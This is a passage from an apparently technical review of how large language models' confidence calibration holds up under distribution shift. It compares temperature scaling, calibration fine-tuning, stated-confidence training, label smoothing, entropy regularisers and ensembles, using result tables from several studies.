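The fitted temperature still helps after the shift, but the model remains overconfident by 20 points. It can also make calibration worse if the new questions are easier. At 95% accuracy, the original model would be overconfident by 3 points, while the rescaled one would be underconfident by 15. A fitted temperature transfers well only if the model's confidence changes along with its accuracy.

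Temperature scaling leaves accuracy under greedy decoding unchanged. With two options per question, it also keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, but with three or more the order can change. For example, a model might give the options probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 on one question and 0.58, 0.42 and 0 on another. It is more confident on the first question, but at a temperature of 2 its confidence is 0.46 on the first and 0.54 on the second.

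### Misspelt questions

The French tests of small edits are a favourable case for temperature scaling because confidence fell about as much as accuracy. Yu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on 840 unedited questions, then applied it to edited versions of the 3,360 test questions. The table shows the results under the heavier edits and the temperature they would have chosen by fitting on edited questions.

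| Model | Temperature from unedited questions | Temperature from edited questions | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.17 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.03 | 2.10 | 0.242 | 0.056 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.89 | 1.81 | 0.168 | 0.061 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.38 | 2.37 | 0.166 | 0.031 |

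ECE fell by more than half in every model, and the Brier score and NLL also improved. Accuracy necessarily stayed the same. Yu and colleagues did not report a measure of ranking.

To recover lost accuracy, they had to change the input, so they ran the questions through a spelling checker that restored apostrophes and accents and corrected likely typos. Under the heavier edits, this raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. Qwen3-8B went from 72.2% to 73.1%, compared with 74.0% on the unedited questions. With the checker, 83 of that model's wrong answers became right and 52 right ones became wrong. For every model, using the checker and the fitted temperature together gave a better Brier score and NLL than using either alone.

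Calibration differed between tasks in ways the overall figures don't show. Before scaling, Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of about 0.4 on product reviews and 0.04 on moral judgements, so no single temperature could suit both. Yu and colleagues found that scaling made NLL worse on some tasks, although it improved NLL overall. Fitting a separate temperature for each task reversed most of this deterioration, but that requires labelled examples of every task and a way to tell which task a new question belongs to.

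### New subjects and formats

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested whether temperature scaling still works when the subject of the questions changes. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all trained with RLHF or DPO, and fitted temperatures on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a medical entrance exam and an elementary science test. On new questions from the same sources, scaling reduced ECE by 42% to 60%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, the reduction ranged from 12% for OLMo 2 7B to 74% for Vicuna-7B.

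This is a mild test, because all four models were 4 to 16 points more accurate on ARC-Challenge than on the original mixture. Their ECE was already lower there before correction. The experiment can't show how the temperatures would perform on a subject where accuracy falls.

A larger shift can make temperature scaling counterproductive. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for versions of the same four models, using either multiple-choice questions like those in the test or Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and replies.

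| Model | ECE without scaling | Temperature from multiple choice | Resulting ECE | Temperature from Alpaca | Resulting ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

For Llama and Vicuna, the temperature fitted on Alpaca data raised confidence when the test questions required lowering it, so calibration was worse than with no scaling. On a two-option question, the temperature fitted on multiple-choice data would lower Llama's confidence from 80% to 65%, while the Alpaca temperature would raise it to 93%. Mistral's Alpaca temperature moved confidence in the right direction but not nearly far enough. OLMo's Alpaca temperature worked almost as well as its multiple-choice temperature.

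If a developer has unlabelled examples of the new inputs, reweighting the old labelled ones can help. Each labelled question's weight is its type's share of the new inputs divided by that type's share of the old set. Suppose 90% of the labelled questions are trivia and 10% are law, and a model answers 80% of the trivia questions and 60% of the law questions correctly. If half of the new questions are about law, trivia questions get a weight of 0.56 and law questions a weight of 5. For the model with 98% confidence on every question, the best temperature then lowers confidence to 70%, the average accuracy on the new mixture.

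*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, gives two conditions for such weighting. The probability of each label for a given input must stay the same, and the old labelled data must cover every kind of new input. Weighting therefore can't help with law questions if the labelled data contains none, and missing data of this kind is the usual difficulty with an unforeseen shift.

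Agreement between sampled answers may transfer better than token probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested an agreement-based calibrator under three kinds of shift: between groups of languages, between mathematics datasets and between question-answering datasets. It had an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.14 under the language shifts, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for token probabilities. A variant that used token probabilities to predict agreement was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse under all three kinds of shift, and between mathematics datasets it did worse than even the uncorrected probabilities. The relation between token probability and agreement evidently varies between datasets, as the best temperature does.

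### Fine-tuning for calibration

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence after RLHF and DPO to preference collapse, in which a model learns to favour one reply far more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct. Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model on 3,000 questions to predict the letter of the correct answer.

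They designed a calibration term to go with this training. It sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence and measures accuracy in each bin. It then penalises the difference between the model's probabilities and a target that gives the top option a probability equal to the bin's accuracy. The term made little difference, so their main CFT results come from runs without it. Without the term, CFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a small set of relevant questions at a low learning rate.

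On new questions from the training sources, CFT reduced ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07 and beat temperature scaling on all four models. The table shows the results on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Original ECE | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with CFT | Original accuracy | Accuracy with CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 52.3% | 61.7% |
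| OLMo 2 7B | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 66.4% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 75.7% | 78.6% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that CFT generalises better than temperature scaling. It did so on OLMo and Mistral, but temperature scaling did slightly better on the other two models. Accuracy rose with CFT on all four models, which is a clearer advantage. The training questions included elementary science in the same multiple-choice format, so the models may have learned useful facts or become better at answering with a letter. The experiment gives no evidence that the lower confidence itself produced more right answers. Xiao and colleagues did not measure how well confidence ranked the answers.

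In a stronger version, they also trained the model to predict the text of the questions and kept the calibration term. Accuracy on the training sources rose by 17 to 23 points, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge was within 1.4 points of ordinary CFT, and ECE was higher on both. They explain the higher ECE by arguing that, above some level of accuracy, a given model can't be perfectly calibrated. This can't be a limit on calibration in general, because a model at any level of accuracy can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

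They also tried training on the calibration term alone. ECE fell almost to zero, but accuracy dropped to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

CFT did much worse in Jin, Wang and colleagues' experiments, although several researchers worked on both papers. When they used it to train models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on the same format, it raised accuracy but left ECE at about 0.24 on all four models. They used a learning rate twenty times higher, with larger batches and the calibration term included. The higher rate may have made the models memorise their training questions, which would explain why accuracy and overconfidence rose together. CFT's benefits seem to depend on stopping training well before models memorise the questions.

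### Raising entropy without labels

Jin, Wang and colleagues' own method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature τ_y and an offset l_y:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(z_y / τ_y + l_y)

Training aims to raise output entropy on held-out inputs, which requires no labels. It also aims to keep the cross-entropy loss on the training data close to the lowest value the network can reach with the current temperatures and offsets. The algorithm estimates that value by taking 20 trial training steps on a copy of the model. It then updates the real model in the direction that raises entropy, and adds a correction if that update alone would not bring the training loss close enough to the estimate.

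Raising entropy first improves an overconfident model's calibration and then makes the model underconfident, and nothing in the entropy objective indicates where to stop. Jin, Wang and colleagues dealt with this by trying up to 12 combinations of learning rates and keeping the one with the lowest ECE, provided that accuracy stayed above 80% of its original level. The ECE values they list for the chosen combinations exactly match their test results, which suggests that they used the test labels to choose.

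The table shows CALM's results on multiple-choice questions after training on Alpaca.

| Model | Original ECE | ECE with CALM | Mean ECE over three seeds | Original accuracy | Accuracy with CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.105 | 0.110 ± 0.085 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.040 ± 0.002 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.089 ± 0.002 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
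| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 0.149 ± 0.121 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

CALM reduced ECE on all four models and did better than the Alpaca temperatures on three, but for Llama and Mistral the result depends heavily on the random seed. Temperatures fitted on labelled multiple-choice questions did better than CALM on every model. They did not reduce accuracy, and they took less than a minute to compute, compared with about two hours for CALM. If CALM's settings do depend on test labels, these temperatures are a fairer comparison than the Alpaca ones.

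Mistral's ECE improved the most, falling by three-quarters, but its accuracy fell by 8 points. When Jin, Wang and colleagues replaced the separate temperatures and offsets with single values, Mistral kept its accuracy, but its ECE was 0.314, hardly better than before. Separate values can change which answer has the highest probability, and in Mistral they often changed it from a correct answer to a wrong one.

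CALM also helped slightly on open-ended questions. When models were trained on one trivia dataset, PopQA, and tested on another, TriviaQA, their average ECE over meanings fell from 0.085 to 0.067. Accuracy was at least as high as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from Vicuna and Mistral, and the test used only 300 questions. As with CFT, the test did not measure ranking.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

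Some methods train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right, rather than recalibrating its token probabilities. This stated confidence is easy for users to read and can apply to a whole reply. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) takes its training targets from the entropy of sampled answers.

Their method has three stages. It first samples several answers to each training question and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It builds a matrix from the similarities between the embeddings, scaled so that its eigenvalues λ_i sum to one, and computes the entropy −Σ λ_i log λ_i. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the entropy is 0.20 nats if s is 0.9 and 0.69 nats if s is 0.1. Unlike semantic entropy, this measure doesn't require deciding whether two answers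 mean exactly the same thing.

The next stage converts entropy into a probability of error. Platt scaling uses the function 1/(1 + exp(−(As + B))), where s is now the entropy score, and chooses A and B to minimise NLL on labelled questions. In the last stage, the model receives a question and its own answer, writes a sentence or two of reflection and outputs the probability u that the answer is wrong. The reinforcement learning reward is 1 − max(0.05, |u − target|), so any estimate within 5 percentage points of the target receives the maximum reward of 0.95.

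Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 factual questions and tested it on new ones and on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They compared their reward with one based on the Brier score, which uses only whether each answer was right or wrong.

| Training | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
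| None, with reflection | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy-derived targets | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

On GSM8K, the entropy-derived targets cut ECE from 0.322 to 0.032 and raised AUROC from 0.538 to 0.667. Much of the gain in ranking came from reflection alone, and the Brier reward produced equally good rankings. The general level of stated confidence distinguished the entropy-derived targets on new subject matter. That level may have suited GSM8K partly by chance, since Jenane and colleagues tested only one model and one shifted dataset. The model estimated its uncertainty only after writing its answers, so the method could not make them more accurate.

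### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. These statements correspond to the two kinds of calibration that Yang and colleagues distinguished. The target for the first statement is the share of the model's sampled replies to the question that are right. The target for the second is 1 if the reply it follows is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six of eight replies are right, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, and the second is 1 for the six right replies and 0 for the other two.

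Each reply earns a reward for being right, another for the correct format, and 1 minus the squared error of each confidence statement. The reward for being right is needed because a model can score full marks for calibration by answering wrongly and stating a confidence of zero. Finlay and colleagues first trained the early confidence alone for 100 to 400 of the 500 steps. Without this stage, the other rewards, which vary more from reply to reply, outweighed the reward for early confidence.

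They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, then tested them on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The table compares CALIBER's confidence after the answer with that of a model trained by RLVR on the same problems, with no reward for calibration.

| Test and model size | ECE, RLVR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, RLVR | AUROC, CALIBER | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, CALIBER |
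|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 7B | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.503 | 0.585 | 38.6% | 38.2% |
| GPQA, 30B | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.503 | 0.731 | 59.9% | 58.0% |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.674 | 0.809 | 64.5% | 63.0% |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.509 | 0.857 | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.627 | 0.669 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| SimpleQA, 30B | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.506 | 0.673 | 5.1% | 4.9% |

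CALIBER improved calibration and ranking in all six comparisons, while accuracy changed by between −1.9 and +0.1 points. In a simpler method, the model states its confidence only after the answer, and that confidence is trained on the share of correct replies. This method had a higher AUROC (better ranking) than CALIBER in five of the six comparisons but a higher ECE (worse calibration) in all six. Stating confidence twice therefore improved the general level of confidence more than its ranking.

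Finlay and colleagues believe that matching each statement to its own target explains the improvement. When they swapped the targets, ECE was higher in all six out-of-domain comparisons, although the smaller model did slightly better on mathematics. The models trained on swapped targets also had a different first stage of training, which may account for some of the difference.

Calibration can still fail badly under a severe shift. On SimpleQA, the models were right about 5% of the time, and their ECE of 0.3 to 0.4 means that their stated confidence was far above their accuracy.

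On the mathematics problems, the 30-billion-parameter comparison model trained to state its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023, almost as low as CALIBER's 0.022. But its confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones barely more often than chance, with an AUROC of 0.508 against CALIBER's 0.797. Its Brier score of 0.143 was almost exactly what it would get by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures to avoid rewarding such predictors.

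CALIBER's accuracy results are also evidence against a simple causal link between stated overconfidence and wrong answers. On GPQA, the 30-billion-parameter model had almost none of the RLVR version's miscalibration, yet it answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The results are weaker evidence about output entropy, which Finlay and colleagues did not measure, because a model can learn to report doubt without spreading its token probabilities more widely.

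## Regularising training to keep entropy up

Regularisation changes the training loss to discourage certainty. Unlike a fitted temperature, which corrects a trained model's confidence but leaves its most probable token unchanged, regularisation affects what the model learns and can change which answers it prefers. It might therefore make the model more accurate on shifted inputs as well as better calibrated. Reinforcement learning uses entropy bonuses for this purpose. Supervised fine-tuning has several equivalents, the simplest being label smoothing and the confidence penalty.

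### Label smoothing and the confidence penalty

Label smoothing changes the target that the model learns to match. It takes a small share ε of the probability and spreads it evenly over all K options:

L = −Σ_k [(1 − ε) q_k + ε/K] log p_k

Here q_k is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for the others. The loss is lowest when the recorded answer has probability 1 − ε + ε/K.

The confidence penalty keeps the original target and subtracts a multiple of the output entropy:

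L = −Σ_k q_k log p_k − β H(p)

If the recorded answer has probability p and the other options share the rest equally, the loss is lowest when

β log(p(K − 1) / (1 − p)) = 1/p

For each loss, the table shows the probability that a model must give the recorded answer to minimise that loss. In the last column, the training data contain one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and the probability shown is for the more common answer.

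| Loss | Two options, one recorded answer | 128,000 tokens, one recorded token | Two options, 70% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

With two options, a confidence penalty of this size leaves the optimal prediction almost certain. In a large vocabulary, the same penalty moves 23% of the probability to other tokens, because spreading a little probability over many tokens raises entropy more than moving it to one. If a model is certain of one token, moving 1% of its probability to a single alternative adds 0.06 nats of entropy, while spreading that 1% over 128,000 tokens adds 0.17 nats for the same increase in cross-entropy.

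The side effect appeared in generated text when Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, added a confidence penalty while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on chat replies. The model's sentences were mostly fluent but contained stray fragments of foreign words and computer code. Label smoothing would cause a similar problem if a model matched its target exactly. With ε at 0.1, about one sampled token in ten would be picked at random from the whole vocabulary, unless the user excluded unlikely tokens.

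Both methods also lower confidence when cross-entropy alone would have produced a calibrated model, as the last column shows. The right strength therefore depends on how overconfident the model would otherwise be on the inputs it will receive.

### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing (ε = 0.1). The table shows their MMLU results.

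| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, ordinary | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| | Tulu3Mixture | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| | OpenHermes | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 63.8% | 63.6% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| | Tulu3Mixture | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| | OpenHermes | 65.4% | 64.6% | 0.038 | 0.016 |
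| Gemma2-2B | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.2% | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| | Tulu3Mixture | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| | OpenHermes | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all nine cases, and again on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point on both tests. The models had trained on general instructions rather than exam questions, so the improvement in calibration carried over to a different kind of input. But both tests are multiple choice, so they would not reveal stray tokens in longer text.

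Smoothing clearly improved the calibration of the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, but had far less effect on the models in that family with 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the ratio between vocabulary size and hidden size, D. The hidden size is the length of the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. They prove that the largest possible gap between the top logit and the rest grows in proportion to √D, if the sizes of the weights and inputs stay within fixed limits. A larger vocabulary needs a larger gap for the same confidence, because the probability is shared among more tokens.

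If a model with a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can raise its top logit at most 20 above all the others, its confidence can reach 0.9997. With a hidden size of 2,048, the largest gap would be about 14 and confidence couldn't exceed roughly 0.92. The smaller model may be unable to become very overconfident about its next token, so a penalty on certainty would have little to correct. Label smoothing can't help an underconfident model, because it only pushes probabilities closer together.

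The results for Gemma2-2B are hard to reconcile with this explanation. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it had the worst calibration in the table and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues suggest that a cap on Gemma2's logits lets it become overconfident. But a cap makes large gaps between logits harder to reach, so by their theorem it should raise the minimum entropy, which limits how certain the model can be. The theorem also doesn't show that real models come close to that limit.

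Label smoothing can also increase the memory needed for training, because its loss depends on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Some implementations of cross-entropy save memory by never storing all the logits, but they don't support smoothing. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens in Gemma2-2B, a standard implementation with smoothing used 28,000 megabytes, while one written by Huang and colleagues used 1,164.

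### Weaker updates on confident examples

Another approach is to reduce how much the model learns from examples on which it is already confident. Chen and colleagues, who found that ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics answers lowered pass@N, proposed a loss that maximises pass@N directly. If the model gives the recorded answer a probability of p, direct coverage optimisation (DCO) minimises

L = −log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

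which is the negative log-probability that at least one of N samples is that answer. The gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

When N is 1, F is always 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. When N is 256, F is 0.88 at p = 0.001, 0.21 at p = 0.01 and 0.00003 at p = 0.05. The model almost stops learning from an example once 256 attempts would very probably include the answer. The loss is still lowest when the model is certain, but the gradient becomes too small for training to reach that point.

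For worked solutions, the relevant probability is that of the final answer, summed over all possible chains of reasoning. Chen and colleagues estimated this probability by sampling 64 solutions per problem during training, which took about ten times as much computation as the training step. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on MATH, with N set to 64.

| Passes over the training set | Pass@1, cross-entropy | Pass@1, DCO | Pass@64, cross-entropy | Pass@64, DCO |
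|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 5.0% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 8.3% | 61.7% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 7.8% | 60.9% | 64.3% |

After five training passes, DCO made models more likely to find a right answer within 64 attempts but less accurate on a single attempt, so it mainly suits tasks with checkable answers. When models answered the out-of-domain AIME24 problems without reasoning, DCO also kept confidence lower and pass@N higher than cross-entropy did. However, pass@N there mainly reflects how many different numbers a model guesses.

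In formal theorem proving, where a computer checks every step, Chen and colleagues applied the loss to individual proof steps. They trained a small model on proofs from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, and allowed it about 4,000 attempts per theorem. On MiniF2F, a separate set of problems, the model proved 37.4% of the theorems after ordinary training. The four versions trained with the new loss proved between 37.0% and 39.5%, so the benefit was small and depended on the setting.

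Li and colleagues' method, GEM, instead changes how training takes probability from tokens other than the recorded one. Cross-entropy lowers the logit of each of these tokens in proportion to its probability. GEM replaces the probabilities with a sharpened version, s_k ∝ p_k^(1/β), with β = 0.7 in the main experiments. If the recorded token has a probability of 0.9 and one alternative has 0.1, the sharpened values are about 0.96 and 0.04, so the update is less than half as large. Unlikely tokens lose even less, which protects alternatives that the model learned in pretraining.

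A model trained with GEM still becomes certain of a memorised reply, but more slowly. Where the data contain several continuations, the optimal model under GEM assigns them probabilities flatter than the true ones. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, it gives the likelier continuation 0.64. A perfectly trained ordinary model would do the same at a temperature of 1/0.7 = 1.43, so any advantage GEM has over raising the temperature must come from imperfect training, such as overfitting to a limited set of replies.

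Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three passes over about 61,000 chat replies. Output entropy on held-out examples was 0.76 nats with GEM, 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.41 with cross-entropy plus weight decay. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the GEM model solved 82.5% of problems at least once in 100 attempts, and the cross-entropy model solved 75.5%. Their success rates on single attempts were almost the same (32.6% and 32.7%). Higher entropy therefore does not necessarily make single replies less accurate, although the sampling used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded unlikely tokens.

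### Regularising what the model already knows

Chen and colleagues found that easy problems make a model more confident without teaching it much. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea by sorting fine-tuning questions according to whether the model could already answer them. They counted a question as known if the model's most probable answer was right under each of ten different prompts, and as unknown if the model never answered it correctly, even when sampling.

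They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on different mixtures of known and unknown questions from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, keeping the total number constant. Calibration generally got worse as the share of known questions rose, on OpenBookQA and two other datasets. With only known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with only unknown questions the two rose together. However, deleting a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA, so removing them was not a reliable remedy.

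Wang and colleagues therefore keep all the questions but regularise only the known ones. Their method, CogCalib, treats an example as known if its current loss is below a threshold, and adds label smoothing or a confidence penalty to the loss on that example. It uses a small labelled set to update the threshold during training. The rule agreed with the slower sorting method about 99% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 84% on open-ended ones.

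The table shows ECE for Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues classify the two ARC tests as small shifts and the four MMLU subjects below them as larger ones.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | CogCalib, label smoothing | CogCalib, confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (in-domain) | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.073 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
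| ARC-Easy | 0.135 | 0.104 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Business | 0.184 | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| Culture | 0.176 | 0.167 | 0.103 | 0.035 |
| History | 0.192 | 0.174 | 0.121 | 0.063 |
| Psychology | 0.234 | 0.213 | 0.148 | 0.095 |

Both versions beat temperature scaling on every test. The label-smoothing version lost much of its advantage under the larger shifts, where its ECE was four to six times its in-domain value. The confidence penalty did better under those shifts, but its strength, β, is hard to set. In a separate test on ARC-Challenge, its ECE was 0.072 with β at 0.1, the value used in the table, but between 0.154 and 0.159 with β at 0.05, 0.075 or 0.125. Temperature scaling achieved 0.123 on the same test, which is better than the penalty at any of those three other values.

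Wang and colleagues found that regularising either every example or a random selection reduced accuracy. When they fine-tuned on 1,000 medical questions the model could not already answer, adding a regulariser consistently lowered accuracy on other tasks, but adding one to known questions made no significant difference. Learning a new answer requires the model to raise that answer's probability, and a penalty on certainty works against this. Huang and colleagues smoothed every example with little loss of accuracy, perhaps because their general instruction data contained fewer new facts that the tests required.

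### Raising entropy on damaged inputs

Some models stay confident when a question is missing words that a person would need to answer it, which suggests that they rely on superficial cues. A regulariser could discourage this by raising output entropy only on such damaged inputs. The model might then learn to use those words when they are present, and so perform better on unfamiliar text.

In *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tested this on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. These are early, small language models that answer a question by marking a span of text in a passage. They damaged training examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, by deleting words such as "the" and "of", deleting the question, shuffling the words in each sentence or shuffling the sentences.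 The loss was cross-entropy on the original examples minus a multiple of the entropy on the damaged ones.

The training raised RoBERTa's entropy to about 11.9 nats, the maximum for this task, on all four kinds of damaged input, while entropy on intact inputs stayed at 1.1 nats. BERT became uncertain on three of the four kinds but could not learn to distinguish shuffled sentences from intact ones.

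The table shows F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, before and after training on all four kinds of damage.

| Test | BERT, ordinary | BERT, regularised | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 88.0 | 88.0 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| SearchQA | 27.3 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 14.4 |
| HotpotQA | 60.6 | 60.7 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
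| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 25.3 |
| NewsQA | 55.8 | 55.3 | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 | 57.9 | 62.7 | 60.6 |

Out-of-domain scores mostly stayed the same or fell, and RoBERTa's score on Natural Questions fell by more than half. The models did no better on two further tests that add misleading sentences to the passages.

Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the damaged text was too unnatural to teach the model anything useful about ordinary text. More specifically, the large losses may have occurred because the model mistook the layout of real web pages for damage and treated readable passages as unanswerable. This is consistent with RoBERTa's score on Natural Questions, which fell to 17.5 after training on shuffled sentences alone. If that is the cause, raising entropy in training created a new weakness to changed inputs.

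Training BERT to be uncertain about one kind of damaged input also affected its uncertainty about other kinds unevenly. Training on inputs without questions, for example, barely reduced its certainty about inputs without function words. A developer would therefore have to anticipate each kind of damage, which is difficult. Current generative models are far larger and train on much more varied text, so the size of these losses may differ for them.

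### Accuracy on shifted inputs

Wang and colleagues' other experiments provide the most evidence on whether a regulariser can improve accuracy under shift. The table averages their out-of-domain results for the version of CogCalib with a confidence penalty. The first four rows each average six tests after fine-tuning with LoRA, which updates only small matrices added to the network. The last row averages five tests after fine-tuning every weight.

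| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CogCalib | ECE, ordinary | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | OpenBookQA | 86.8% | 86.8% | 0.120 | 0.073 |
| Llama 2 13B | OpenBookQA | 70.5% | 71.3% | 0.240 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3-8B | MedMCQA | 59.5% | 60.1% | 0.144 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 61.4% | 65.4% | 0.198 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3-8B, all weights | ARC-Challenge | 67.1% | 70.4% | 0.287 | 0.087 |

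ECE fell substantially in every case, but accuracy rose by more than one point in only two. ECE fell further in Llama 2 13B than in the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, yet accuracy rose only a fifth as much. If overconfidence were the main cause of the errors, one would expect accuracy to rise most where overconfidence fell most.

The two larger gains probably reflect damage from ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinary model scored 66.8% on ARC-Challenge, its training dataset, when Wang and colleagues updated every weight, compared with 81.4% when they used LoRA. CogCalib raised the 66.8% to 70.2%, about the same gain as on the shifted tests, so it improved the model in general rather than its robustness specifically. After training on HotpotQA, nearly all of the gain came from two sets of science questions, on which accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points. Average accuracy on the other four tests rose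 by 0.3 points.

GEM shows a similar but smaller benefit. Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the original on six general tests, including MMLU and school mathematics. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points after ordinary fine-tuning on chat replies and by 0.3 points with GEM. The weights also stayed closer to their original values with GEM, which Li and colleagues consider a reason for the smaller drop.

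Both methods may therefore help by making the model forget less, with higher entropy as a side effect. A lower learning rate or fewer training steps would also keep a model closer to its original weights. A useful test would compare GEM and CogCalib with ordinary fine-tuning stopped at the same distance from the original weights. If the regularised models were still more accurate on shifted inputs, smaller changes to the weights could not fully explain the gain.

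## Ensembles and disagreement between models

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models. Like a higher temperature, averaging raises output entropy, but only on inputs where the models disagree. If they agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, the ensemble becomes less certain where it is more likely to be wrong. Averaging can also correct some wrong answers, which temperature scaling can't do.

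### How averaging changes entropy

Suppose M models give the distributions p_1 to p_M over the possible answers, and p̄ is their average. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

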